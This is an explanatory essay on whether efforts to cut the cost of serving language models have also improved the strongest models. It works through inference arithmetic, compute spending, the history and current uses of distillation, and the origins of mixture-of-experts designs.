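# Has commercial pressure to cut the cost of running AI models made the strongest models better?

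## What does it cost to run a language model, and how could cutting that cost make the best models better?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it one token at a time. A token is about three quarters of an English word. Most of the program consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, by which it multiplies its input to predict the next token. Developers set these numbers through training, in which they run the model on trillions of tokens of text, compare its predictions with the tokens that actually followed, and adjust every parameter slightly to reduce the error. Running the trained model to produce output is called inference. When someone types a question into ChatGPT or Claude, a copy of the model performs inference on specialised chips in a data centre.

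A company trains a given model once, and the cost is the same however many people use it. Serving the model, which means answering users' requests, takes chips, power and time for every request, so the serving cost rises with the number of users and the length of the answers.

That recurring bill gives anyone who sells AI a reason to look for cheaper ways to run it, and engineers have found many. In distillation, a small model learns to reproduce the outputs of a large one. In a mixture-of-experts design, each token passes through only a few of a model's many sub-networks. Low-precision arithmetic uses fewer bits for each number, and more efficient forms of attention reduce the work of relating each token to the ones before it. People often credit commercial pressure for these methods. It is less clear whether they have raised the frontier, the highest capability any model has reached at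 a given time, or have only made existing capability cheaper.

### The size of the bill

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, disclosed its accounts in autumn 2026 before selling shares to the public. Its largest operating expense was compute, the use of chips and the data centres that house them. Compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. The company told investors that it wants to keep improving its revenue per dollar of compute, but that figure fell from just over 2 to 1.72 in the next quarter. Compute costs rose to $9.9 billion, or 58% of revenue, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. Part of the rise came from the price of chips rather than how well Anthropic used them, since it bought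 about half of the quarter's compute under short-term contracts at much higher prices. Even so, a method that cut the whole compute bill by a tenth would save almost $1 billion a quarter.

Serving is only part of that total. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, split its compute roughly equally between the two uses in 2025, after using more for research than for inference in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

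Research includes much more than the training runs that produce released models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs for released models. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data and other research. Training is therefore a continuing expense, even though a company pays to train each model only once.

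### Counting operations

Two rules of thumb cover most of the arithmetic:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

serving operations per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

Both the 2 and the 6 go back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), a study of how performance grows with a model's size, its data and its computation. The 2 counts the operations per parameter in a forward pass. For each token, the model multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how much each parameter contributed to the error. This takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass because, as *CWM* (2025) explains, the computer must find gradients for the inputs to each layer as well as for the weights. The backward pass therefore adds about four operations per parameter to the forward pass's two, for a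 total of about six per token.

The word "active" matters because some models use only some of their parameters on any one token. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, already counted operations per active parameter, since one of the models in its comparison used half of its parameters at a time. Both rules leave out attention. That was a safe simplification for the models that paper analysed, in which attention typically took less than 10% of the computation. But attention's share grows with the length of the text, so the rules understate the computation needed for very long documents.

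Training a model with 70 billion parameters, all of them active, on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion operations, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴. Serving one token takes 140 billion operations, so serving has used as many operations as training once users have received 45 trillion tokens. That is three times the number of training tokens, and the ratio is the same for a model of any size, as long as the same parameters are active in training and serving. A popular model can pass that point. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, observed that the cumulative cost of running models had grown to match, and in some cases exceed, the cost of training them.

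### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

The cost of running a model also depends on how fast the chip can read the model's parameters from memory. The chip has to fetch each parameter before it can multiply by it, and memory is slow compared with arithmetic. Fetching and arithmetic happen at the same time, so the slower of the two determines how fast the model runs.

Whether arithmetic or fetching weights takes longer depends on what the model is doing. When it reads a prompt, a phase engineers call prefill, it processes all the tokens in parallel. The chip fetches each weight once and uses it on every token of the prompt, perhaps a thousand times, so arithmetic is the limit. When the model writes the answer, a phase called decode, each new token depends on the one before, so the model has to make a full pass through its weights for every token. With a single user, the chip then does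 only one or two operations for each byte it fetches, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). An H200, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips, needs about 206 operations per byte before arithmetic becomes the limit, by the figures in *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026). Its arithmetic units are therefore idle nearly all the time during decode for one user.

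At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter model's weights fill 140 GB. Suppose a chip has room for them and can read 8 TB of memory a second. Reading the weights once then takes 140 GB ÷ 8,000 GB per second, or 17.5 milliseconds. Each token takes at least that long, so a single user gets at most about 57 tokens a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic.

This formula gives a minimum time, and real systems take longer. *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (2026) applies it to a small model with 1.48 billion parameters on a consumer graphics card. The calculated maximum speed was about 316 samples a second, and the measured peak was 200, or 63% of that. Attention and the overhead of starting each calculation accounted for the gap.

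When 32 people use the 70-billion-parameter model at once, the chip still reads the weights once per step, but it applies them to 32 conversations and writes a token for each. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares the fetch to one trip to a warehouse that fills many orders. Each user still gets about 57 tokens a second, while the chip produces roughly 1,800 in total. This cuts the cost per token by a factor of 32 without changing the model. The technique is called batching, and it makes serving much cheaper per token for a company with many users than for one with few.

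Batching has a limit, which Erdil put into a formula. In words, for a model on one chip with short texts:

time per step = the larger of (bytes of weights ÷ memory speed) and (2 × parameters × users ÷ arithmetic speed)

The arithmetic term grows with the number of users, while the memory term stays the same. The best batch size is where the two are equal, which is about 206 users with 16-bit weights and a chip like the H200. Adding a user costs almost nothing up to that point, but beyond it everyone waits longer and the cost per token stops falling.

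Serving many users at once saves less money when their conversations are long. To write each new token, the model rereads not only its weights but also the KV (key-value) cache, which stores information about all the earlier tokens. Users can share the reading of the weights, but each conversation has its own cache. Erdil calculates that Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, has to read 36 GB of cache for every token it writes when a conversation is 100,000 tokens long. Its weights total about 244 GB, so with more than about seven such conversations, the model reads more cache than weights. At $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip, reading the cache alone costs about $6 per million tokens written.

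Even when a chip serves many conversations at once, decode leaves much of its arithmetic capacity unused. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) works through a case with 64 simultaneous conversations, in which the arithmetic units ran at 12% of their capacity while the memory was 80% busy. Erdil estimated that decode at practical speeds uses the hardware three to five times less efficiently than prefill does. For Meta's Llama 3 70B at 16 bits, he calculated that a million tokens would cost about $0.11 if an H100's arithmetic units were never idle, but that generating them costs $0.70 in the best realistic setup. This gap is why providers charge several times less for a token the user sends than for one the model writes.

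It also lowers the break-even point. If training uses chips about as well as prefill does, the figure in the earlier example falls from 45 trillion tokens to between 9 and 15 trillion when measured in chip time instead of operations. Recent models add to the imbalance because many write long chains of reasoning before they answer. *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) found that this reasoning takes place almost entirely in decode, where memory limits speed.

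In ordinary training, as in prefill, the text already exists, so the model can process thousands of tokens in parallel, and arithmetic is usually the limit. Reducing the number of operations per token should therefore help with both training and serving. A method that only reduces memory reads during decode makes answers cheaper but does little for ordinary training. The exception is reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many attempts at a task, called rollouts, and learns from their scores. The model produces rollouts through decode, so making decode cheaper also lowers the cost of this kind of training.

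### The access effect and the performance effect

If somebody finds a way to get more from each unit of computation, does that benefit the people who want what already exists or the people trying to build something better? *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) answers a version of this question for data. Let f(d) be the performance that a system reaches with a quantity of data d. The paper assumes that more data always helps and that, beyond some point, each addition helps less than the last. An improvement in data efficiency then has the same effect as giving everybody more data, so performance becomes f(g(d)), where g(d) is larger than d.

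Any given level of performance therefore now takes less data, so more people can reach it, which Tucker and colleagues called the access effect. Anyone who keeps using the same amount of data gets higher performance, which they called the performance effect. On a graph with data along the bottom and performance up the side, both effects are the same movement of the curve, measured leftward for the access effect and upward for the performance effect.

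Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, carried the idea over from data to computation. Their model has three lines:

p = f_a(b)

b = f_h(i)

p = f_c(i) = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on computation for training, b is the number of operations it buys, and p is the resulting model's performance on some objective measure, such as its error in predicting text. The function f_h is the price performance of hardware, which turns money into operations, and f_a is algorithmic efficiency, which turns operations into performance. Applying f_h and then f_a gives f_c, the overall return on investment. Both f_h and f_a improve with time, so a developer can get better performance for the same money or the same performance for less.

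The access effect is easier to notice. Training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But a developer who still spent $1,000 could get a better classifier than before. Pilz and colleagues concluded from this that the biggest spenders tend to keep their lead, because the improvement that lets a small firm match last year's best model usually also improves this year's best. The conclusion fails where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so greater efficiency on such a task can do little except lower the price.

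Pilz and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency broadly enough to include running a model, but they analyze only training. The restriction matters because cheaper training improves performance almost automatically, since a developer who spends the same budget can train a larger model or train one for longer. Cheaper serving does not improve a model by itself, and it can make the model slightly worse if the saving comes from rounding its parameters. It can widen access, but it makes the best models better only if someone uses the saving to improve them.

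To cover serving, the scheme needs a second input. Performance as the user meets it depends on b, the operations spent on training, and also on the computation spent on each answer, which can be called a:

p = F(b, a)

A company can use a serving saving to raise either one.

The company can raise a by serving a larger model. Suppose engineers store each parameter of the 70-billion-parameter model in one byte instead of two without harming its answers. The weights shrink to 70 GB and a step takes 8.75 milliseconds. The company can keep the savings, or it can serve a model with 140 billion parameters at the old speed of 17.5 milliseconds per step. Someone has to train that larger model first, which takes twice as many operations on the same text. The savings don't pay for the training, but they remove one reason not to do it, which is that the larger model would have been too slow or too expensive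 to sell.

The same model can also perform better by writing more before it answers. If a token costs half as much, the same fee pays for twice as much reasoning. On problems where longer reasoning helps, this improves results without any new training, and it is probably the quickest way that cheaper serving leads to better performance.

The ways to raise b are less direct. A company can move money or chips from serving models to research. By Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic in 2025, halving the cost of inference would have freed about $1.35 billion, enough to increase research compute by a third. That calculation assumes fixed demand and prices, but cheaper service attracts more use, and competitors may force a company to pass its savings on to customers, as in the price war of 2026. How much of the money goes to training runs is an empirical question.

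The last route doesn't depend on anyone deciding to reinvest savings. When training consists partly of generating text, as with rollouts in reinforcement learning or a teacher model's outputs in distillation, making tokens cheaper to generate also makes training cheaper. This directly improves algorithmic efficiency as Pilz and colleagues define it (f_a).

### Three answers, and how to choose between them

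Pressure to serve models cheaply may be a real source of progress at the frontier. Companies pay enormous serving bills every month and can measure any improvement in dollars. That justifies having skilled engineers work on details of memory traffic and number formats that academic researchers might find tedious. Their work then contributes to stronger models by one of the routes above. If this is right, some methods first developed to serve models cheaply should later have been used to make better ones.

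Sceptics reply that pressure to cut serving costs mainly produces cheaper versions of existing models. Someone has to build a strong model before anyone can compress it or train a small one to imitate it. Many serving methods save memory reads during decode, which isn't what takes up most of the time in ordinary training. A lower price is enough to widen access, but building a better frontier model takes a separate decision and usually more money. On this view, the steep fall in the price of AI is real and valuable, but it is evidence of the access effect and only very weak evidence of the performance effect.

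Cheaper serving and stronger models may also go together because both result from a scarcity of computation. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips wants to get more from each one. Spending figures give this explanation some support. Anthropic spent about one and a half times as much on research compute as on inference in 2025, and OpenAI used more compute for research than for serving customers in 2024. Laboratories like these would care about efficiency even if they sold nothing. Sales help pay for the chips, so commerce still affects the pace of research, though on this account it would not be the reason anyone thought of a particular method.

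Each of these answers may be right for some methods. Pressure to cut serving costs might have contributed a lot to distillation and very little to mixture-of-experts, or the reverse. It therefore makes more sense to ask the same three questions about each method separately.

The best evidence of whether a method was created to cut the cost of serving a model is what its inventors wrote and measured at the time. If they reported how long users wait or how much a deployed system costs, cheaper serving was probably a goal. It probably wasn't if they reported training time or accuracy at a fixed training budget, even if every provider later adopted the method to save money. Stated motives are imperfect evidence, since researchers also write to please reviewers and employers, but they are more reliable than guessing from later use.

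A cost-cutting method counts as having improved the strongest models only if developers later used it in a model that was at the frontier when it came out, or if it let them reach higher performance on a fixed budget. A cheap copy that almost matches its original does not count. A controlled comparison at equal cost is strong evidence. A developer's report that a leading model used the method is weaker evidence, because the model might have been as good without it. Such reports have also become scarce. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. The public evidence therefore comes disproportionately from companies that still publish their methods, and they may not be typical.

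Nobody can observe a world in which OpenAI and Anthropic never sold anything, so we have only indirect signs of whether a method would have appeared without customers. Invention at a university, or years before there was a market, suggests that customers were not necessary. So does independent discovery by several groups with different aims. Another sign is which bottleneck the method relieves. A laboratory with no users would still gain from a method that saves arithmetic, because training needs arithmetic. It would have had far less reason to save memory reads during decode, at least until reinforcement learning required it to generate text in bulk. Even a method that was first developed for serving and later improved the strongest models may have been discovered anyway, in which case customers mainly affected when it was discovered.

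## Did distillation begin as a way to serve models cheaply, and has it improved the strongest ones?

Distillation needs a strong model to imitate, which fits the sceptics' account of cost-cutting very well. But several laboratories now use it to make their largest models, training a student the same size as its teachers.

### How a student learns from its teacher

A language model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

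p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, p_i is its probability, and T is the temperature, which is normally 1. Suppose a teacher assigns logits of 5, 3 and 1 to three candidates for the next token. At temperature 1, their rounded probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At temperature 4, they are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, in the same order but much closer together.

In ordinary training, the student learns only which token came next, with a target of 1 for that token and 0 for all others. The teacher's probabilities also show how wrong each other answer is. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the example of a photograph of a BMW. A good classifier gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but still a far higher one than "carrot", and a student can learn from that difference.

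At temperature 1, the teacher gives the third token a probability of only 0.02, so the student could get it badly wrong and hardly increase its error. At temperature 4, the teacher gives that token 0.19, so the same mistake adds more to the student's error. The student trains at the teacher's temperature, and it can match 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 only if its own logits are also two apart. When it later runs at temperature 1, it gives 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, as the teacher does.

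If the correct answers are available, the student can learn from them too:

loss = w × (error on the correct answer, at temperature 1) + (1 − w) × T² × (mismatch with the teacher, at temperature T)

Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a small w. A high temperature weakens the teacher's part of the training signal, by a factor of about sixteen at temperature 4, and multiplying by T² restores it.

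They first tried this on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller one made 146 errors after ordinary training, but only 74 when it also learned to match the large network's probabilities. They then removed every 3 from the images used to train the smaller network. After they corrected a single number that made it answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned the shape of a 3 from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

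For a language model, the teacher supplies a set of probabilities like this at every position in a text, over a vocabulary that can exceed 100,000 tokens. A simpler variant trains the student on text generated by the teacher. This doesn't require access to the teacher's probabilities, but it loses most of the information in them.

### The origin in serving costs

Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) described the idea before it was called distillation. They wanted to replace ensembles, which are groups of models that vote or average their predictions, with compressed models. An ensemble is usually more accurate than any of its members, but running it means running all of them. They had in mind companies like Google that process a great many inputs, as well as pocket computers with little storage and hearing aids with little computing power. They reported that their compressed models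 usually lost no significant performance, so they hoped to preserve accuracy. Caruana, quoted in FastML's *Geoff Hinton's Dark Knowledge*, explained that developers could learn with one model and deploy another up to 1,000 times smaller.

Hinton and colleagues, who all worked at Google, started from the same problem. They open their paper by complaining that an ensemble may take too much computation to deploy to a large number of users. Judging by what its inventors wrote at the time, distillation did begin as a way to serve models cheaply, although the computation needed to run a model also mattered on hearing aids and pocket computers, where no provider was paying for each answer.

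They measured accuracy, however, and their main experiment didn't make the model any smaller. They took a speech recogniser with 85 million parameters, a slightly outdated version of the one in Android's voice search, and trained ten copies from different random starting points. The ordinary model classified 58.9% of short slices of sound correctly, and the ten copies together reached 61.1%. A single model distilled from the ten, the same size as the ordinary one, reached 60.8%. Its word error rate was 10.7%, the same as that of the ten together and slightly lower than the ordinary model's 10.9%.

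The distilled model could give users higher accuracy than the ordinary one at the same serving cost. Distillation therefore improved the best speech model Google could afford to serve, but not the best one it could build, because the ensemble was still slightly more accurate on slices of sound.

The teacher's probabilities also reduced how much data the student needed. With 3% of the training data, ordinary training gave 44.5% accuracy, while a student that learned from the probabilities of a model trained on all the data reached 57.0%. This still required training the first model on all the data, but its probabilities could then be reused.

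Dean gave another account of distillation's origin in February 2026, in Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*. The team at Google was working with 300 million labelled images and got much better results by training specialist models for different groups of images, such as mammals or indoor scenes. Serving about 50 specialists together was impractical, so the team looked for a way to compress them into one model. Vinyals told a similar story later that year in The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*. He added that the distilled model was much more accurate than any single model they could have trained on the raw data.

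The 2015 paper doesn't quite match these recollections. It describes 100 million images and 61 specialist models, which raised accuracy from 25.0% to 26.1% when used alongside the general model. It also says the researchers had not yet shown they could distil the specialists back into a single network. Dean and Vinyals may be remembering later work, or they may be mixing up several experiments after a decade. The speech result supports Vinyals's general point, but the paper gives no figures to support his claim about images. Both men's accounts do match the paper on the motive, which was to make a group of models practical to serve.

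### Gemini Flash and the previous Pro

Google sells Gemini in a large version, Pro, and a smaller, faster version, Flash, which it trains using distillation. Dean told Latent Space that for several generations the new Flash had been as good as the previous Pro, or even substantially better. Vinyals said the same at the launch of Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2026, and added that he had not expected the pattern to continue for so long. Google has also simplified the method by using one excellent teacher instead of 50 and dropping the tricks with temperature, but it is otherwise close to the one in the 2015 paper.

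In December 2025 Google began making Gemini 3 Flash the default model in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. According to Search Engine Journal, Dean said the model's speed and low cost let Google run AI in search at such a large scale.

A model that beats last year's Pro has caught up with last year's frontier. Dean said that Google needs a frontier model before it can distil it into a smaller one. He also said that some of Google's models are internal and not necessarily meant for release. Google released Flash first in the 3.5 generation, so for a time a Flash model could have been the best Gemini available to the public even if Google had a better model internally.

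It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from distillation, because each generation brings better data and designs as well. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from a Chinese company that publishes its models, reports that the small V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters, beat the older V3.2, with 37 billion, on most of the company's tests. DeepSeek ran these tests on the base models, before the later stage of training in which it used distillation, and credited a more efficient design. A new small model can therefore overtake an old large one for reasons other than distillation, and Google has not said how its own Flash model would have performed without a teacher.

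The claim that Flash matches the old Pro also depends on what the tests measure. In Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), the researcher Denain wrote that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks. If so, the price of a given capability has fallen less than benchmark scores suggest. Denain gave no data for this, and considered the fall in price, roughly five to ten times a year, very fast even after allowing for the effect.

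Some of what looks like brittleness may come from the student's size. DeepSeek found that V4-Flash could match the larger V4-Pro on reasoning when given more tokens to think with, but still lagged on knowledge and on the hardest tasks that require a model to act on its own. On one test of factual recall, the base version of V4-Flash scored 30.1% and that of V4-Pro 55.2%. A small model trained without a teacher would also have trouble storing facts. Dean argues that a model shouldn't use scarce parameters to remember obscure facts it can look up. He also said that Google relies on private tests kept out of the training data, which guards against scores inflated by prior exposure to the questions, though outsiders can't check the results. None of this rules out that imitation itself makes models brittle. A fair test would compare a distilled model with an ordinary one of the same size on unfamiliar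 tasks.

Flash may still help the strongest models indirectly. Dean argued that people give models harder tasks as the models improve, and that the failures show Google what to fix in the next generation. A model cheap enough to run in every Google search exposes many such failures. How much they have helped improve any later Pro model is unknown.

### When imitation costs less than ordinary training

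Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, examined whether a laboratory that wants the best possible model for its money should train a teacher at all. In experiments at Apple, they trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula that predicts how well a student will do, measured by its error in predicting the next token.

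Their accounting extends the rules of thumb for counting operations. With the usual approximation for large models, the full cost is

6 × student parameters × student tokens + 2 × teacher parameters × student tokens + 6 × teacher parameters × teacher tokens

The first term is the compute used to train the student, the second is the compute used to run the teacher over the student's text to get its probabilities, and the third is the compute used to train the teacher. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter teacher already exists, and a company wants to distil it into a 7-billion-parameter student on one trillion tokens. Training the student takes 4.2 × 10²² operations, and running the teacher takes 1.4 × 10²³, more than three times as many. With the same total compute, the company could have used ordinary training on about 4.3 trillion tokens. Distillation is worthwhile only if the teacher's probabilities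 help the student more than the extra text would, or if several students can use the same probabilities.

Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation is more efficient than ordinary training if the teacher already exists or has another use, such as serving customers, and if the student's training budget is below a threshold that rises with the student's size. Above that threshold, ordinary training does at least as well. Ordinary training is always more efficient when the teacher would have to be trained solely to produce one student.

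A company like Google easily meets the first condition, since it builds and sells Pro anyway and can then distil it into Flash. But a laboratory training its strongest model yet has no stronger teacher of its own, and the results suggest that it shouldn't build one just for distillation.

A better teacher can make the student worse. Busbridge and colleagues observed that once the teacher improves past a certain point, the student can no longer imitate it and the student's error begins to rise. In other runs, the student outperformed its teacher. They also got the best students at temperature 1, which fits Vinyals's remark that Google no longer bothers with temperature tricks.

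These experiments used models far smaller than frontier models and covered only the first stage of training, on ordinary text. In later stages, a laboratory can have a better teacher model that is no larger.

### Merging specialists into one flagship

After learning from ordinary text, a modern model goes through reinforcement learning, and doing this on mathematics can make it worse at something else. A developer can avoid this by training several copies of the model, each in one field. Each copy becomes a specialist that beats the original in its field, at the same size and serving cost. The developer then has to combine these skills in one model, which is close to the problem Dean described with his 50 image models.

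According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek distilled reasoning skills from a model in its R1 series, which writes long chains of thought, into its general flagship, and this notably improved the flagship's reasoning. For V3.2, a year later, DeepSeek trained specialist models in several fields and then trained the final model on text they had written, as *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes.

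Training on the specialists' text has a weakness. The student practises on its teachers' attempts, but when it works alone it has to continue from its own, mistakes included. On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student do the writing. Ma and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, use several teachers and proceed as follows:

1. The student receives a problem and writes an attempt.
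2. The system sends the attempt to the specialist for that field.
3. The specialist reads it and works out how likely it would have been to write each token.
4. The student becomes more likely to write the tokens that the specialist favours, and less likely to write the others.

The correction for each token is log(specialist teacher's probability) − log(student's probability). If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the correction is log(0.1 ÷ 0.5), or about −1.6, and the student learns to avoid that token in that context. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the correction is about +0.5. Ordinary reinforcement learning often gives one score to an attempt thousands of tokens long, whereas this method corrects the student at every token.

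It also takes little chip time, because the specialist only processes the student's text and doesn't generate its own. In Xiaomi's system, the specialists checked finished attempts while the student was still generating others, so they added almost no time.

Xiaomi used the method for MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) compares the student before and after merging with the best teacher for each test:

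| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT, February 2025 (competition mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (research on the web) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

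The merged model matched or slightly outperformed its specialists in mathematics and programming. In web research it recovered only about a third of the specialist's advantage, and its creative writing got worse. These losses don't fit the report's claim that the method keeps the strongest teacher's peak performance in every field. Even so, the method produced a better model at the same serving cost.

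Ma and colleagues found that on-policy distillation combined the skills better than five other methods did. They tested a smaller model, with 30 billion parameters, on mathematics, software engineering and following instructions. On a scale where the starting model scores 0 and the specialists score 1, on-policy distillation reached 0.937. Training one model on all three fields at once reached 0.882, training a student on the specialists' text reached 0.824, and training on one field after another reached 0.775. Averaging the specialists' parameters reached only 0.328, though a more careful way of combining the parameters reached 0.857.

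Distillation's lead over joint training is narrow. Joint training did better on two of the five tests, and the gap in software engineering, 50.4% against 48.8%, is eight problems out of 500, which each model attempted only once. The whole distillation procedure also took more training. Each specialist trained on 150,000 to 175,000 attempts, about as many per field as joint training used, before distillation began. The student then needed only about 25,000 attempts to match its teachers at following instructions.

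Its practical advantages may matter more. Teams can work on different specialists at the same time, each with its own methods, and a failed run in one field doesn't force the others to start again. These research benefits would be just as useful to a laboratory with no customers. A single model is also convenient to serve, but Ma and colleagues present their goal as one model that is good at everything.

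Xiaomi also suggests repeating the process, using the merged model as the starting point for new specialists. Ma and colleagues tried one further round in mathematics and instruction following. The new specialists scored 1.030 and the new merged model scored 0.986. Repetition therefore helped, but the merged model was still slightly below the average of the first specialists. In this process, new ability comes mainly from reinforcement learning, and distillation then combines it in one model.

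The choice of teacher mattered a great deal. When Ma and colleagues replaced the mathematics specialist with a much larger and stronger model that they had not trained from the same starting point, the student scored 45.6% on AIME 2025, about where it had started, compared with 51.5% with its usual teacher. With a different version of the loss, training collapsed and the score dropped below 1%. The outside model behaved too differently from the student for its corrections to help. A laboratory therefore can't use this recipe unchanged to distill a competitor's stronger model.

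Other developers have quickly adopted specialist merging. DeepSeek-V4 uses more than ten teachers, and distillation entirely replaces V3.2's mixed reinforcement learning stage. DeepSeek compares probabilities for every token in the vocabulary because it found that using only the token the student generated often made training unstable. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists into a model with 250 billion parameters, and *Micius-Flash* (2026) merges four. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also lists Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) explains that Xiaomi added a reward for correct answers when training its later MiMo-V2.5, so that the student could surpass its teachers.

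Distillation began as a way to serve ensembles cheaply and now helps to build flagship models. It is less certain that it has improved the strongest models, because the developers that describe it in detail were somewhat behind the frontier. DeepSeek acknowledged in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that its model was weaker than the best closed models on complex tasks. It also estimated that V4-Pro trailed the frontier by three to six months. The leading American companies disclose much less. When a Latent Space host suggested to Dean that distillation could merge skills from reinforcement learning without losing any, Dean replied by describing how well it works for small models.

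## Was the mixture-of-experts design invented to save on training or on serving?

MiMo-V2-Flash, the model in which Xiaomi merged several specialists, has 309 billion parameters but uses only 15 billion of them on any one token, because it is a mixture-of-experts model. The experts are parts of a single model and learn together from the same text, whereas the specialists that Xiaomi distilled were complete models.

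### How the layer works

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Attention layers relate the token to earlier ones, and feed-forward layers, which usually hold most of the parameters, process each token separately. In an ordinary, or dense, model, every token uses all of these parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of the feed-forward layers with sets of parallel networks, called experts, and a small router that selects which experts process each token.

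Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, wrote the layer's output as

y = Σ_i G_i(x) × E_i(x)

Here x is the list of numbers that represents the token, E_i(x) is the output of expert i, and G_i(x) is the weight the router gives that expert. The router gives every expert a score, keeps the k highest, and turns those into weights with a softmax. The other experts get a weight of zero, so the chip doesn't need to run them. If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2, the weights are 0.73, 0.27, 0 and 0. The chip runs only the first two experts and adds 0.73 times the first expert's output to 0.27 times the second's. The router repeats this for every token, and each mixture-of-experts layer has its own router.

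Without some correction, a router tends to send everything to a few favourites. Shazeer and colleagues observed that experts chosen often early in training learn faster, which makes the router choose them even more. The usual remedy is to add a penalty to the training error. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, used this one:

penalty = α × N × Σ_i f_i × P_i

N is the number of experts, f_i is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, P_i is the average probability the router assigns to that expert, and α is a small constant, set to 0.01 in the paper's experiments. With four experts and tokens split evenly among them, the penalty is α × 1. If the router sends every token to the same expert with probability 1, the penalty is α × 4.

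Fedus and colleagues also capped the number of tokens each expert could take, because an overloaded expert delays the other chips. The cap is the number of tokens divided by the number of experts, plus a margin. With 1,024 tokens, eight experts and a 25% margin, each expert accepts up to 160 tokens, and any surplus tokens skip the layer. In their experiments, typically fewer than 1% of tokens skipped it.

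A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, while a dense model uses all of them. *GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a Google model with 1.2 trillion parameters. Each of its mixture-of-experts layers has 64 experts and uses two per token, so only 96.6 billion parameters, or 8%, are active for each token. The number of operations per token depends only on the active parameters, but the total determines how much memory the model fills and affects how much knowledge it can store. Du and colleagues found that the model did especially well on questions that test stored facts.

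### What the inventors were trying to do

The mixture-of-experts design goes back to *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), by Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Toronto. They wanted to reduce interference, which arises when one network learns several subtasks and the changes that help with one of them spoil another. On recordings of vowels from 75 speakers, mixtures of four or eight simple experts reached the target error after about 1,100 passes through the training data, while ordinary networks with a similar number of parameters needed 2,200 to 2,400. Both kinds classified 90% of the test examples correctly. They measured speed of learning and didn't discuss the cost of running the finished system, which their design couldn't have lowered because every expert processed every input.

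In *Learning Factored Representations in a Deep Mixture of Experts*, work done at Google, Eigen, Ranzato and Sutskever (2013) hoped to build larger networks that would need little computation to run once trained and would be easier to train on many chips in parallel. They objected that a normal network has to run in full on every input. Their own network still ran in full, because it blended the outputs of all the experts. They left running only the top few experts for future work.

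Shazeer and colleagues, including Hinton and Dean, took that step in 2017. Hinton and Dean had written the distillation paper with Vinyals two years earlier, but this time the team's stated problem was training. A larger dense model needs more operations per example and more examples, so its training cost grows roughly with the square of its size. The team wanted to add parameters without adding operations.

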